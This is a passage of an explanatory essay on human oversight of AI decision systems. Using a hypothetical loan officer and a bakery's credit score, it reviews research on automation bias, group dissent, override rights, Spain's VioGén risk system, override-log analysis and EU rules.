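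A second experiment removed the conflict with fairness and closely resembled the bakery's case. An AI had labelled a loan as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. The researchers then told them, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because participants would know to discount the label if the gap had caused it. Yet they offered 25.6% less for the explanation. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers explained this logic to them.

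The credit officer could easily make the same mistake. Because she knows about the roadworks, she might feel no need to see why the score is high, even though she needs the reason to judge whether to ignore the score. The bank could ask officers whether they know of anything missing from the system's data, and show those who say yes whether it affected the score.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

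Another proposal is for the AI to give reasons for and against a loan without recommending a decision. This addresses the authority a recommendation carries, because the officer has none to disobey and her manager has none to compare her decision with.

This is still mostly a proposal. Okoone reports that the researchers who ran the MIT Solve experiment suggest testing it. The nearest evidence is a study that *AI Watchdog* cites, in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but less than complete solutions did. Withholding the verdict also has an obvious drawback where the AI is the better judge. The physicians in Microsoft's study would probably benefit from a list of evidence, but they would be unlikely to match the system that compiled it.

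### Advice from several AIs

If one AI has too much authority, a bank might consult several. This doesn't necessarily leave more room for the officer's own view. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast and then saw advice. They gave an "enterprise" AI a weight of 0.65, which left 0.35 for their own forecast. When they saw a "personal" AI as well, the two AIs received 0.37 and 0.28, and their own forecast again kept 0.35. The second AI gained its influence at the expense of the first. (The estimates are imprecise, and the 0.65 could plausibly be anything from 0.42 to 0.79.)

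Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three or five AIs with 348 online workers in Japan. The workers predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They recorded their own answer, saw the AIs' predictions one by one, and then decided. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

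Three AIs were better than one for predicting income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating, but not clearly better for predicting reoffending. Five were no better than three. Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table covers cases where a worker's first answer differed from that of most of the three AIs.

| Prediction | Kept a right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer: one AI dissenting | Switched to the right answer: AIs unanimous | Switched to the right answer: one AI dissenting |
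|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Most workers who had recorded a right answer abandoned it when all three AIs advising them were wrong. When one of the three dissented, workers were far more likely to keep a right answer, but also much less likely to accept a correction to a wrong one. Dissent therefore reduced both over-reliance and sensible reliance. With five AIs, the benefit of a lone dissenter was less clear. A three-to-two split seems mainly to have confused people, whose answers were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

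Some workers said they felt they had to go along with the majority. But average ratings of pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and workers who felt more pressure switched more in only one of the nine groups. Most workers may have taken agreement among the AIs as evidence, which was often reasonable because the AIs tended to be right when they all agreed.

Mishra and colleagues removed that justification in the used-car experiment. They had the same model assess each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together, and chose the cars so that the final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. Showing people that the assessments agreed still raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them that the assessments conflicted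 changed nothing. An officer who had written "approve" would probably find it harder to stand by her answer if three similar models all rated the bakery as high-risk from the same accounts.

### A private answer and a public decision

Suppose the bank requires the officer to record her judgement first, and she writes "approve" before seeing the high-risk score. If she is 60% sure that the score is wrong, but would need to be 75% sure to risk her manager's blame for overriding it, she still refuses the loan. Recording her judgement first may keep her from talking herself out of her doubts, but it doesn't lower the 75% threshold.

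Letting the manager see first answers could make things worse. Almog's freelancers, who all answered before seeing the advice, followed good advice less often when their evaluator could see them change their answers. In a branch that punishes overrides, officers would probably shift their first answers towards the AI's instead. An officer who has read the accounts can often guess what the system will say, and the safest first answer is the one that matches it. The bank's files would then appear to show officers and the AI independently agreeing on almost every loan, which would look like strong evidence that the score is reliable.

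If the bank instead hides first answers from managers, officers can be honest. The bank could then compare their private answers with their final decisions and with how the loans it granted turned out. A branch where officers privately disagree with the score on 30% of files but override it on 1% may have a manager who discourages overrides, although some of those officers will have changed their minds for good reasons. These comparisons don't help the bakery, which gets its loan only if someone with the power to approve it reads the officer's answer while the file is still open.

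## Organising dissent in groups with seniors and juniors

Suppose the bank discusses doubtful loans at a weekly meeting. The officer can now mention the roadworks while the bakery's file is still open, but she has to do it in front of the head of credit, who has just agreed with the score. Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a copilot who notices a danger may have to tell a captain he is wrong.

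### Training junior crew to challenge captains

In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon. Its captain had been concentrating on a landing-gear fault, although his crew had mentioned the falling fuel. Airlines began introducing crew resource management (CRM) in the early 1980s, which trains junior crew to raise concerns and captains to listen to them. Hospitals and offshore oil companies later copied it.

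People who take the training seem to learn from it. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, a meta-analysis of 16 evaluations, reports large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. It is harder to establish whether the training prevents accidents. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 published accounts from aviation and other fields, reported that its true impact was still unknown.

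Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. They coded 14,128 remarks by captains and junior crew for whether the speaker raised a hazard and how the others responded. Someone raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. A single remark by anyone, including the captain, was enough to count, but the result still suggests that complete silence is rarely the problem. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew ignored him and looked for a light on the ground.

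Crews who listened poorly to concerns also heard fewer of them. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a later analysis of 412 incidents, found that listening to concerns helped teams regain an accurate understanding of what was happening, which made the incidents less severe. The 172 accidents can't show how often speaking up works, because they exclude flights on which the captain heeded a warning and landed safely.

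Juniors at airlines from countries with higher power distance raised hazards less often. An increase of 50 points on Hofstede's scale cut the odds that a junior's remark raised a hazard by about a third, which would, for example, reduce the share of such remarks from 14% to about 10%. Captains from high-power-distance countries raised hazards more often and were no worse at listening to their juniors, so the difference seems to lie in what juniors are willing to say.

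After airlines began to introduce crew resource management (CRM) training, crews listened better but raised hazards less often, and these changes appeared only where power distance was low. The fall in warnings may be a sign that the training worked, since a captain who listens the first time doesn't need a second warning, and crews who avoided an accident aren't in the data. Noort and colleagues conclude that the training needs adapting to more hierarchical settings. That is plausible, but they assumed that every airline started CRM in 1981. If airlines in hierarchical countries adopted it later, the training would look less effective there than it was.

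This is a reason for the bank to train the head of credit as well as the officers. A course that only teaches officers to speak up may have the least effect in the branches that need it most.

### Juniors first

A safeguard that takes less effort is to have the most junior person speak first, as British courts martial do to stop junior members from copying senior ones. Suppose three people would each judge 70% of loans correctly, with independent errors. If they all write down a view before anyone speaks, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the head of credit speaks first and the other two agree with him, the group is right 70% of the time, the same as if he had decided alone.

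Having juniors write down their judgements is safer than having them speak in turn, because the second might copy the first. But if the AI's score is at the top of every file, they all see it before they write and might copy that too. The rule works best if the bank also hides the score until everyone has recorded a judgement, although fear of the head of credit can still affect what an officer writes.

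There seems to be no experiment in which juniors spoke first about an AI's recommendation. The nearest evidence is from *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), which varied whether groups discussed a problem before or after seeing an AI's answer. The 46 students worked on 19 logic puzzles, 22 students alone and the rest in six groups of four with no ranks. Everyone first answered privately. The simulated AI was right on 13 puzzles (68%), including the first nine, so students had time to start trusting it before it made a mistake.

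Groups that discussed first improved their accuracy from 50% to 58% through discussion, then to 75% once they saw the AI's answers. Groups that saw the AI's answers before talking went from 58% to 79%. Discussing first seems to have made groups less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but more likely to reject its corrections. These groups also had one minute to consider the AI's answer, while the others had two, which might explain why they used it less. There were too few groups for the 4-point difference in final accuracy to mean much.

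### Whether groups rely on AI less than individuals

Natali and colleagues also found that groups were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer when the AI gave a different one. Individuals with the AI were right 69% of the time, about the same as the AI alone, while both kinds of group did better. Some of the groups' advantage probably comes from having four people's answers to draw on, and their lead over the AI alone could be due to chance.

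By contrast, Chiang, Lu and colleagues found that groups predicting whether defendants would reoffend relied on an AI more than individuals did, and over-relied on it more. In a later paper, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), they suggest that some group members treated the AI's prediction as a starting point, while others followed the majority or wanted to avoid conflict.

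The tasks may explain the disagreement. When one student spots the AI's mistake in a logic puzzle, she can usually prove it to the other three. Nobody can prove that a defendant won't reoffend, so a doubter has only her opinion to set against the AI and anyone who agrees with it. Lending is mostly like predicting reoffending, although the officer could prove the roadworks exist with a photograph. If this explanation is right, a meeting will help most when someone has evidence that the others can check, and may make over-reliance worse when people have only hunches.

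### Three seniors and a junior

Participants in those two experiments had no ranks. Researchers at UNIST, a university in Ulsan, South Korea, assigned ranks in two experiments on whether an AI can make it easier for a junior to disagree.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three seniors and one junior chosen at random. Each group held two 20-minute discussions in an anonymous online chat, one to choose an employee to promote and one to choose a company to hire as a contractor. Each choice had a safe option, an ambitious one and a compromise. The instructions told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior usually began as the only dissenter.

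The seniors also had some power over the junior. Participants believed that seniors would receive a gift card worth 20,000 won (about $14) and juniors one worth 15,000, and that the seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior had earned the other 5,000. In fact, everyone received 20,000 won.

Each group held two discussions, one without AI and one with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot summarised the emerging majority view and posted a polite counterargument, usually as a question, after about every eight messages. With the chatbot, juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.92 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with the decision from 4.08 to 4.96. Seniors' satisfaction rose less. Psychological safety, which is how safe people feel speaking up, did not clearly change for juniors or seniors. One junior was glad not to be the only person with a different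 opinion. A senior found the AI useful at first, but increasingly ignored it.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used the same set-up with 96 people in 24 groups, and added a way for the junior to disagree anonymously. In half the groups, the junior could send the AI a private message, which it paraphrased and posted as its own view. Only the junior knew about this feature. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that nobody could tell which objections came from a person. In the other half, the AI posted only its own counterarguments. Every group again held one discussion without AI.

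| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and anonymous relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors felt less psychologically safe, more marginalised and less satisfied when they had the relay, while seniors' ratings hardly changed. The researchers had expected it to help. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier description of the system, presented it as a way to increase psychological safety.

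The paper also reports that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence for this is weak. Juniors typed about 23% more text without sending more messages, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The fall in psychological safety is much clearer, although only 12 juniors used the relay.

The benefit of AI counterarguments also has less support than two separate experiments would provide. With counterarguments, juniors' psychological safety has the same average and spread in both papers, so the larger experiment probably includes the 12 groups from the smaller one. If so, the two papers report the same finding on satisfaction.

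Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude that neither form of AI support was enough to change what groups decided. A simple vote would have favoured the three seniors nearly every time, and neither task had a right answer, so these results don't mean that the decisions were bad. The experiments can show that juniors felt better about a discussion, but without right answers they can't show that the group judged better as a result.

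These studies also tested deference to seniors, not to an AI's recommendation. The AI never recommended a decision that the group might wrongly accept. For the bank, the studies are evidence about what happens after the head of credit has agreed with the score.

### Why anonymity backfired

Seniors gave the junior's objections less weight because they thought a machine had written them. One told the researchers, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Some seniors also noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's, which made it seem contrary for the sake of it. Since each person sent about 15 messages in a discussion, the AI would have posted roughly seven times. If a junior used the relay once or twice, her view would have appeared among five or six automatic objections, and the seniors had little reason to look for it.

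The junior, however, knew which message was hers, so she felt rejected when the seniors ignored it. An automatic counterargument might still make her feel that somebody was on her side, even if the seniors ignored it. One junior had expected her opinion to get more recognition if the AI put it forward, and felt intimidated when it didn't.

Using the relay was also awkward. Juniors had to follow the public discussion, decide what to tell the AI and then wait for its next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on. One complained that the AI had made her idea sound too formal. Juniors also could not take credit for a good point, and one participant wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

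At the bank, the relay might hurt the officer's case even more. The head of credit can ask her how she knows that roadworks closed the street, but if the claim comes from an AI with no data on roadworks, he may reasonably suspect that the AI made them up.

This is a failure of one kind of anonymity, since several participants said they might have paid more attention to messages presented as a person's. A bank could collect written objections from everyone at the meeting, including seniors, and read them out as the views of unnamed colleagues. But only one person at the meeting has visited the bakery, so everyone would know who had mentioned the roadworks. Lee and colleagues still see a possible use for the AI relay in organisations that punish open dissent severely, where feeling ignored may be better than losing one's job.

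### Assigning someone to disagree

Another old remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group favours. An officer given this role by the head of credit is blamed less for disagreeing, because she is doing her assigned job. Chiang and colleagues cite research in which appointed advocates improved group decisions. They also cite research suggesting that dissent is most persuasive when it is sincere, and that people who play the role worry about whether the group will still accept them.

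The protection has a drawback similar to that of the anonymous relay. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of files, and an officer who is free to stay silent objects to 60% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. When she objects, there is a 40% chance that the AI is wrong, which is a good reason to reopen the file. If her job is to object to every file, her objection leaves the chance at 10%, and only the content of her argument can change the head of credit's mind.

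An appointed advocate is therefore most useful when she has facts that others can check. The bank could ask her to look for information missing from the system's data, and to say openly when she finds none, so that colleagues would still have reason to take her objections seriously. Rotating the role would also prevent them from dismissing one person as the colleague who always objects.

### An AI that argues against an AI

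Software can take the role, and it has no career to risk. Chiang and colleagues tested this with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three, without ranks. For each of eight defendants, participants made their own prediction about reoffending, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case by chat and then voted. The researchers had deliberately trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. Its predictions were correct for 37.5% of the defendants in that group and 62.5% of the others in the pool.

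In some groups, a second AI, built on GPT-3.5, played devil's advocate. The researchers tested four versions, which argued against either the majority's initial view or the first AI's prediction, and either posted three criticisms at the start or took part throughout. Only the version that challenged the AI's prediction throughout produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, and the evidence is borderline (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong nearly a fifth of the time. The researchers found no effect of any version on how often groups followed wrong predictions, the error a devil's advocate is meant to prevent.

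People who worked with the most successful version gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and their group's teamwork. This is a reason for caution about the UNIST results, which are based on how satisfied people felt, because a dissenter that makes a meeting more pleasant may not make the group more accurate.

In these experiments, an AI dissenter did not merely replace one authority with another. If groups had started deferring to the devil's advocate that always opposed the AI's prediction, they should have rejected more right predictions as well as more wrong ones, and their accuracy would probably not have improved much. In the UNIST groups, the AI had too little authority to change most decisions.

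The risk could be greater with a more persuasive model. In the Japanese experiment with panels of AIs, described earlier, workers were more likely to keep their own answer when one AI dissented from the others, whether that answer was right or wrong. An officer who can't judge a file might side with whichever AI argues better.

The people in charge also decide how the AI dissenter behaves. A head of credit who finds it tiresome can have it speak less often, or rebut its weaker arguments to make his own position look stronger. He might cite its presence as proof that the meeting heard the other side. Lee and Lee warn that the organisations that most need such a system may be the least likely to adopt it, or may use it to serve the majority. They argue that AI should prompt a group to reflect, but that the organisation should remain responsible for making dissent safe.

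An AI needs less authority to ask a question than to win an argument. Lee and colleagues recommend short questions about what the group has overlooked, and suggest requiring each member to reply briefly before the vote so that seniors can't ignore the questions. At the bank, the AI could ask whether anyone knows why the bakery's takings fell. The officer would then be answering a question instead of contradicting the head of credit, who could ask her for the dates of the roadworks.

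## Giving people the right to overrule the AI, and recording its use

Suppose the officer gives the head of credit the dates of the roadworks, and he agrees that the score is misleading. Somebody still has to approve the loan. The bank's rules already allowed the officer to approve it and she didn't, so the right to overrule the AI is not enough on its own. The bank can also name who decides, protect people whose reasonable overrides turn out badly, and keep records to check whether overrides improve decisions.

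### Who may overrule

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a brief from the European Data Protection Supervisor, explains why they often couldn't do so in practice. They had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

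The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists what an institution can do about such problems. Job descriptions should state that staff may override the system, and each shift should have a maximum workload. When a person disagrees with a high-confidence output, a documented tie-breaker should settle the matter, if necessary by passing it to senior management. Staff should also have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a general fault.

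The power to report a fault in the system could matter a great deal at the bank. If the roadworks hurt twelve businesses on the same street, an officer who overrode all twelve scores might look like a habitual rebel. If she could instead report one fault in the system, she would be seen as having found a problem with it.

The EDPS offers no evidence that institutions which follow more of these recommendations make better decisions. But the recommendations do address a real weakness. As the law firm DLA Piper notes in a comment on the checklist, an organisation may call the system's output a recommendation while its internal process treats it as the default decision.

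A better rule for the bank might let any officer put a refusal on hold for two days by recording a relevant fact that the system lacks. A named senior underwriter would then have to decide and sign a written explanation. With one name on the decision, nobody could assume that someone else had checked the file. But the bank shouldn't give this job to someone it rewards for closing files quickly. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff formally had to review the notices. According to the EDPS brief, many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

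### When a reasonable override fails

An underwriter who overrides the AI for good reasons will still sometimes be wrong. Suppose 90% of overrides are well reasoned and the rest are careless, and that 20% of the well-reasoned ones fail, compared with 50% of the careless ones. Out of 1,000 overrides, 180 well-reasoned ones and 50 careless ones would fail. If a manager punished every failure, 78% of the punishments would be for well-reasoned overrides.

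The bank should therefore judge an individual override mainly by what the underwriter knew at the time. A promise to do this may not be enough, since managers in Kremer's experiment cut bonuses even for overrides that turned out well. A safer arrangement would have a colleague from another branch read the file as it stood on the day of the override, without knowing whether the borrower later defaulted.

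Results still matter over a longer period, because a bank that judged overrides only by the reasons given would teach its staff to write persuasive notes. If half of one underwriter's last 40 overrides failed, compared with 20% of her colleagues' overrides, her reasons are probably worse than they sound.

The protection also has to cover reasonable decisions to follow the AI. If the bank forgave failed overrides but still blamed people for accepting scores that turned out to be wrong, a cautious employee would override at the slightest doubt. The EDPS brief recommends looking for the causes of a failure in the design of the system, its alerts and its procedures before blaming the operator. This would protect employees whether they followed the AI or overrode it.

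### The 95% figure from Spain

Spain's VioGén system shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether people are using their right to overrule. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers a questionnaire about her case. VioGén adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines what protection she gets. According to the interior ministry's current rules for the police, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), the system has handled the cases of more than 831,500 women and 7.1 million risk assessments since 2007.

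Officers reportedly leave the risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. The EDPS brief, which takes this figure from an external audit, notes that it could reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers exercise any judgement of their own. The audit is *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. It concludes, less cautiously than the brief, that officers are delegating their agency to the system.

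Eticas took the 95% figure from a 2014 thesis by Zurita Bayona, which predates both the 2019 version of the questionnaire and the new system, VioGén-2, whose rules took effect on 30 June 2025. The ministry never gave Eticas access to the original dataset. Eticas reports that officers could raise the risk level but not lower it. If so, an officer who thought the level was too high had to leave it unchanged, which counted as agreement. Officers' real agreement with VioGén may have been well below 95%.

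Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a court case that complicates this account. In September 2020, the court ruled against the interior ministry over officers' poor protection of a woman who had reported her husband. VioGén had rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level at the time, without making further enquiries. The ban on lowering the level may have come later, or the officers may have had a way around it. Either way, a log would record this as independent judgement, although the woman would have been better off if the officers had deferred to VioGén. The 2025 rules abolished the lowest level. Under them, the officer makes the final decision, agreeing or disagreeing with the system based on the available information and his experience.

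Deaths are the most disturbing evidence about VioGén, but they do not show whether officers use their judgement. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low-risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The AI Incident Database mentions a review of 98 such killings, in which 55 of the victims had been rated at negligible or low risk.

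That is more than half, but about 87% of active cases in 2021 had one of those two ratings. If the other 43 victims had higher ratings, women rated at medium risk or above made up 44% of those killed but only 13% of active cases. On that assumption, they were roughly five times as likely to be killed as women with lower ratings, even though the police were supposed to protect them more. The comparison is crude because the killings come from different years, but it suggests that the score has some predictive value. It doesn't show whether an attentive officer could have recognised the danger to the 55 victims with lower ratings.

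Eticas cites more useful evidence, a study which observed that officers relied more on the score when the pandemic increased their workload. If officers agreed with VioGén only because it was right, the extra work should have made little difference, unless the mix of cases also changed. The finding supports the view that some of the agreement came from a lack of time to think.

### Reading an override log

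Researchers can learn more from a log if they can check it against cases whose right answer is known. Suppose specialists spend several days on each of 200 old files to establish the correct risk level, and find that VioGén got 180 right and set the other 20 too low. Suppose also that two police stations handled these same 200 files, and each raised the level in ten.

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
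| Left the level unchanged | 95% | 95% |
| Raised it when VioGén was too low | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Raised it when VioGén was right | 1 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Final levels that were right | 188 (94%) | 172 (86%) |

Officers at Station A improved on VioGén, which was right 90% of the time, while those at Station B made its results worse. Station B's officers raised 5% of the wrong risk levels and 5% of the right ones, so they would have done as well by choosing ten files at random.

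The two rates in the middle of the table are the ones to look for in a log. If a system is right 90% of the time, it makes nine sound recommendations for every bad one, so overrides improve accuracy only if staff are more than nine times as likely to override a bad recommendation as a sound one. Station A easily meets this standard. If the system were right 99% of the time, a 5% override rate would itself be a bad sign, because at least four in five overrides would be mistakes.

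Twenty errors are enough to distinguish these stations but not to rank their officers. Station A detected 45%, but its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%, and the score of an officer who had handled two of the 20 files would be almost meaningless.

Override records can help show whether officers are using their own judgment, even when nobody knows which risk ratings were correct. In an earlier version of VioGén's questionnaire, a score of up to 21.886 points meant low risk, and anything higher meant medium risk or above. An officer with a little extra information about the danger should override a low-risk rating more readily when the score is 21.8 than when it is 12. If a station's override rate is the same for both scores, its officers probably aren't weighing their information against the score.

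A bank can run the same check on loans near its cut-off. It can also compare busy days with quiet ones and check whether officers opened the accounts before accepting a score. These checks require a log of agreements as well as overrides. Under the EDPS checklist, institutions should record and analyse every override. This is necessary, but override records alone would never reveal an officer who accepts forty scores in ten minutes.

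The bank also has to be careful about judging decisions by whether loans are repaid, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This makes overrides look worse in the log than they are. To correct for it, the bank would need to approve a small random sample of the loans it would otherwise refuse. The police can't run a similar test by withholding protection at random, and if they successfully protect a woman rated high-risk, her rating may look like a false alarm because she came to no harm.

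Override rates also make bad targets. The checklist suggests override frequency as a performance indicator for oversight, but a branch with a 5% override quota could meet it by imitating Station B. A very high rate is no better, since according to the same checklist, a system that needs frequent human correction is deficient and should stay out of use until someone fixes it.

### Inserting known errors

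An organisation can also create cases whose answers it already knows, instead of reconstructing the right answers to old ones. The EDPS brief describes how airport security does this with Threat Image Projection. The software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed each one. This gives her practice at finding things that rarely turn up, and her employer a record of how often she finds them.

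The EDPS checklist recommends a similar exercise for automated decisions. Organisations should regularly insert anomalies and record how accurately and quickly staff respond, provided that this doesn't impair staff's work or affect real people. The bank could add invented applications to the queue, some with scores that an attentive officer could recognise as wrong, and remove them before any money moved.

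The result depends largely on which errors the bank inserts. An officer might catch every score attached to the wrong company but miss every score distorted by a temporary fall in takings, so a test made up of obvious slips would give the bank false confidence. Some inserted files should also have surprising but correct scores, because otherwise an officer could get full marks by rejecting anything unusual.

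Inserted errors may change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If the system is wrong on 1% of real files and the bank inserts enough errors to raise this to 5%, officers have five times as much reason to look. That is useful if the bank keeps inserting errors, but a one-off audit would overstate how careful officers are for the rest of the year. In the organisation-chart experiment, managers at companies that already listed AI agents on their charts missed most of the planted errors, and staff with forty files waiting may well do worse.

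The checklist also recommends that auditors sample decision logs, for example 10% of them, and include different kinds of outcome. If an officer handles 1,000 files and overrides the AI in 50, a simple random sample of 10% would contain only about five overrides, so auditors should sample overrides and agreements separately. The EDPS brief points out that such reviews happen after the decision, when the harm may already have been done.

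### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. An organisation can't avoid this restriction by adding a person who merely signs off on the decisions. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines saying that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but says that nobody has fully defined what makes it meaningful.

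Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

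None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, says that most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but that an amendment adopted in May postponed those for high-risk systems. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

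One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly gave Brussels more time and left the Act's real problems in place, chiefly that it demands too much. By contrast, Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

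Awareness of automation bias may also do little to reduce it. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. An officer can know that people over-rely on scores and still accept the one in front of her, especially if she has to justify rejecting it in writing.

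### The case against relying on overseers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that laws like these can do harm. The paper examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, but according to Green, the great majority of the research suggests that people can't do so reliably, and that they accept bad advice and override good advice. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically in ways that make decisions harsher or less fair.

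Human oversight that fails wastes officials' time and also makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. Suppose someone objects that the bank's AI is unreliable for businesses with a temporary fall in takings. The bank replies that an officer reviews every score, and the objection no longer persuades people, even though officers rarely correct anything. When the system then wrongly refuses a loan, the bank can blame the officer for failing to step in, although the officer is a junior employee who did not choose the system.

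Green's main example is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies that built it had far more influence over its use than the detective did.

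Green therefore rejects overrides as a way to fix a bad algorithm. If officials don't trust an algorithm to decide without many overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. If the algorithm ignores something that matters, they should change it to account for it.

### Overseers in lending and hiring

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports much of this argument. The researchers ran an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They first measured how hard 500 other people worked at a task and how trustworthy they were in a game with money, then used these data to train two AI systems, a generic one designed for accuracy and a fair one designed not to disadvantage people by gender or nationality.

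The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to, with or without a recommendation from one of the systems. They were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair one. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and it shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians, so their oversight did not prevent it from discriminating. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices put back some of the bias that the system had avoided.

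The professionals may have cared about discrimination and still missed it, because it is often visible only across many decisions. If an AI preferred the man in 60 of 100 evenly matched pairs, none of those recommendations would look wrong on its own. An individual reviewer couldn't see the pattern, but someone with the whole log could find it in an afternoon.

In follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that ignorance was not the only problem, and it fits the view that staff do what they think their superiors want. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the combined decisions of people and AI, giving decision-makers data on their biases, and letting them justify their overrides.

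The professionals had no special knowledge of the candidates like the officer's knowledge of the roadworks, so the experiment tested only one of the reviewer's jobs. Participants also criticised the choice of candidate characteristics and the weight given to each.

### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to a loan, so Green's advice to change any algorithm that ignores something important is not enough. A bank could add a field for roadworks, but next year the missing fact might be a flood or the owner's illness. Even if an algorithm assesses most files better than any available alternative, a person who adds a missing fact can still improve its decisions. Green also cites an exception, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So some people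 can do this job in some conditions, and an institution needs to find out whether its own staff can.

Green would let government agencies use algorithms to help people make decisions, but not to make decisions alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

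For VioGén, this would mean publishing figures like those in the table for Stations A and B. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reports that the published research on VioGén is fairly positive, but that critics object to researchers who work on the tool evaluating it. Eticas has asked for independent audits, and its *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* recommends that officers add a written justification to each score. The justifications would show what officers considered, but not whether they were right.

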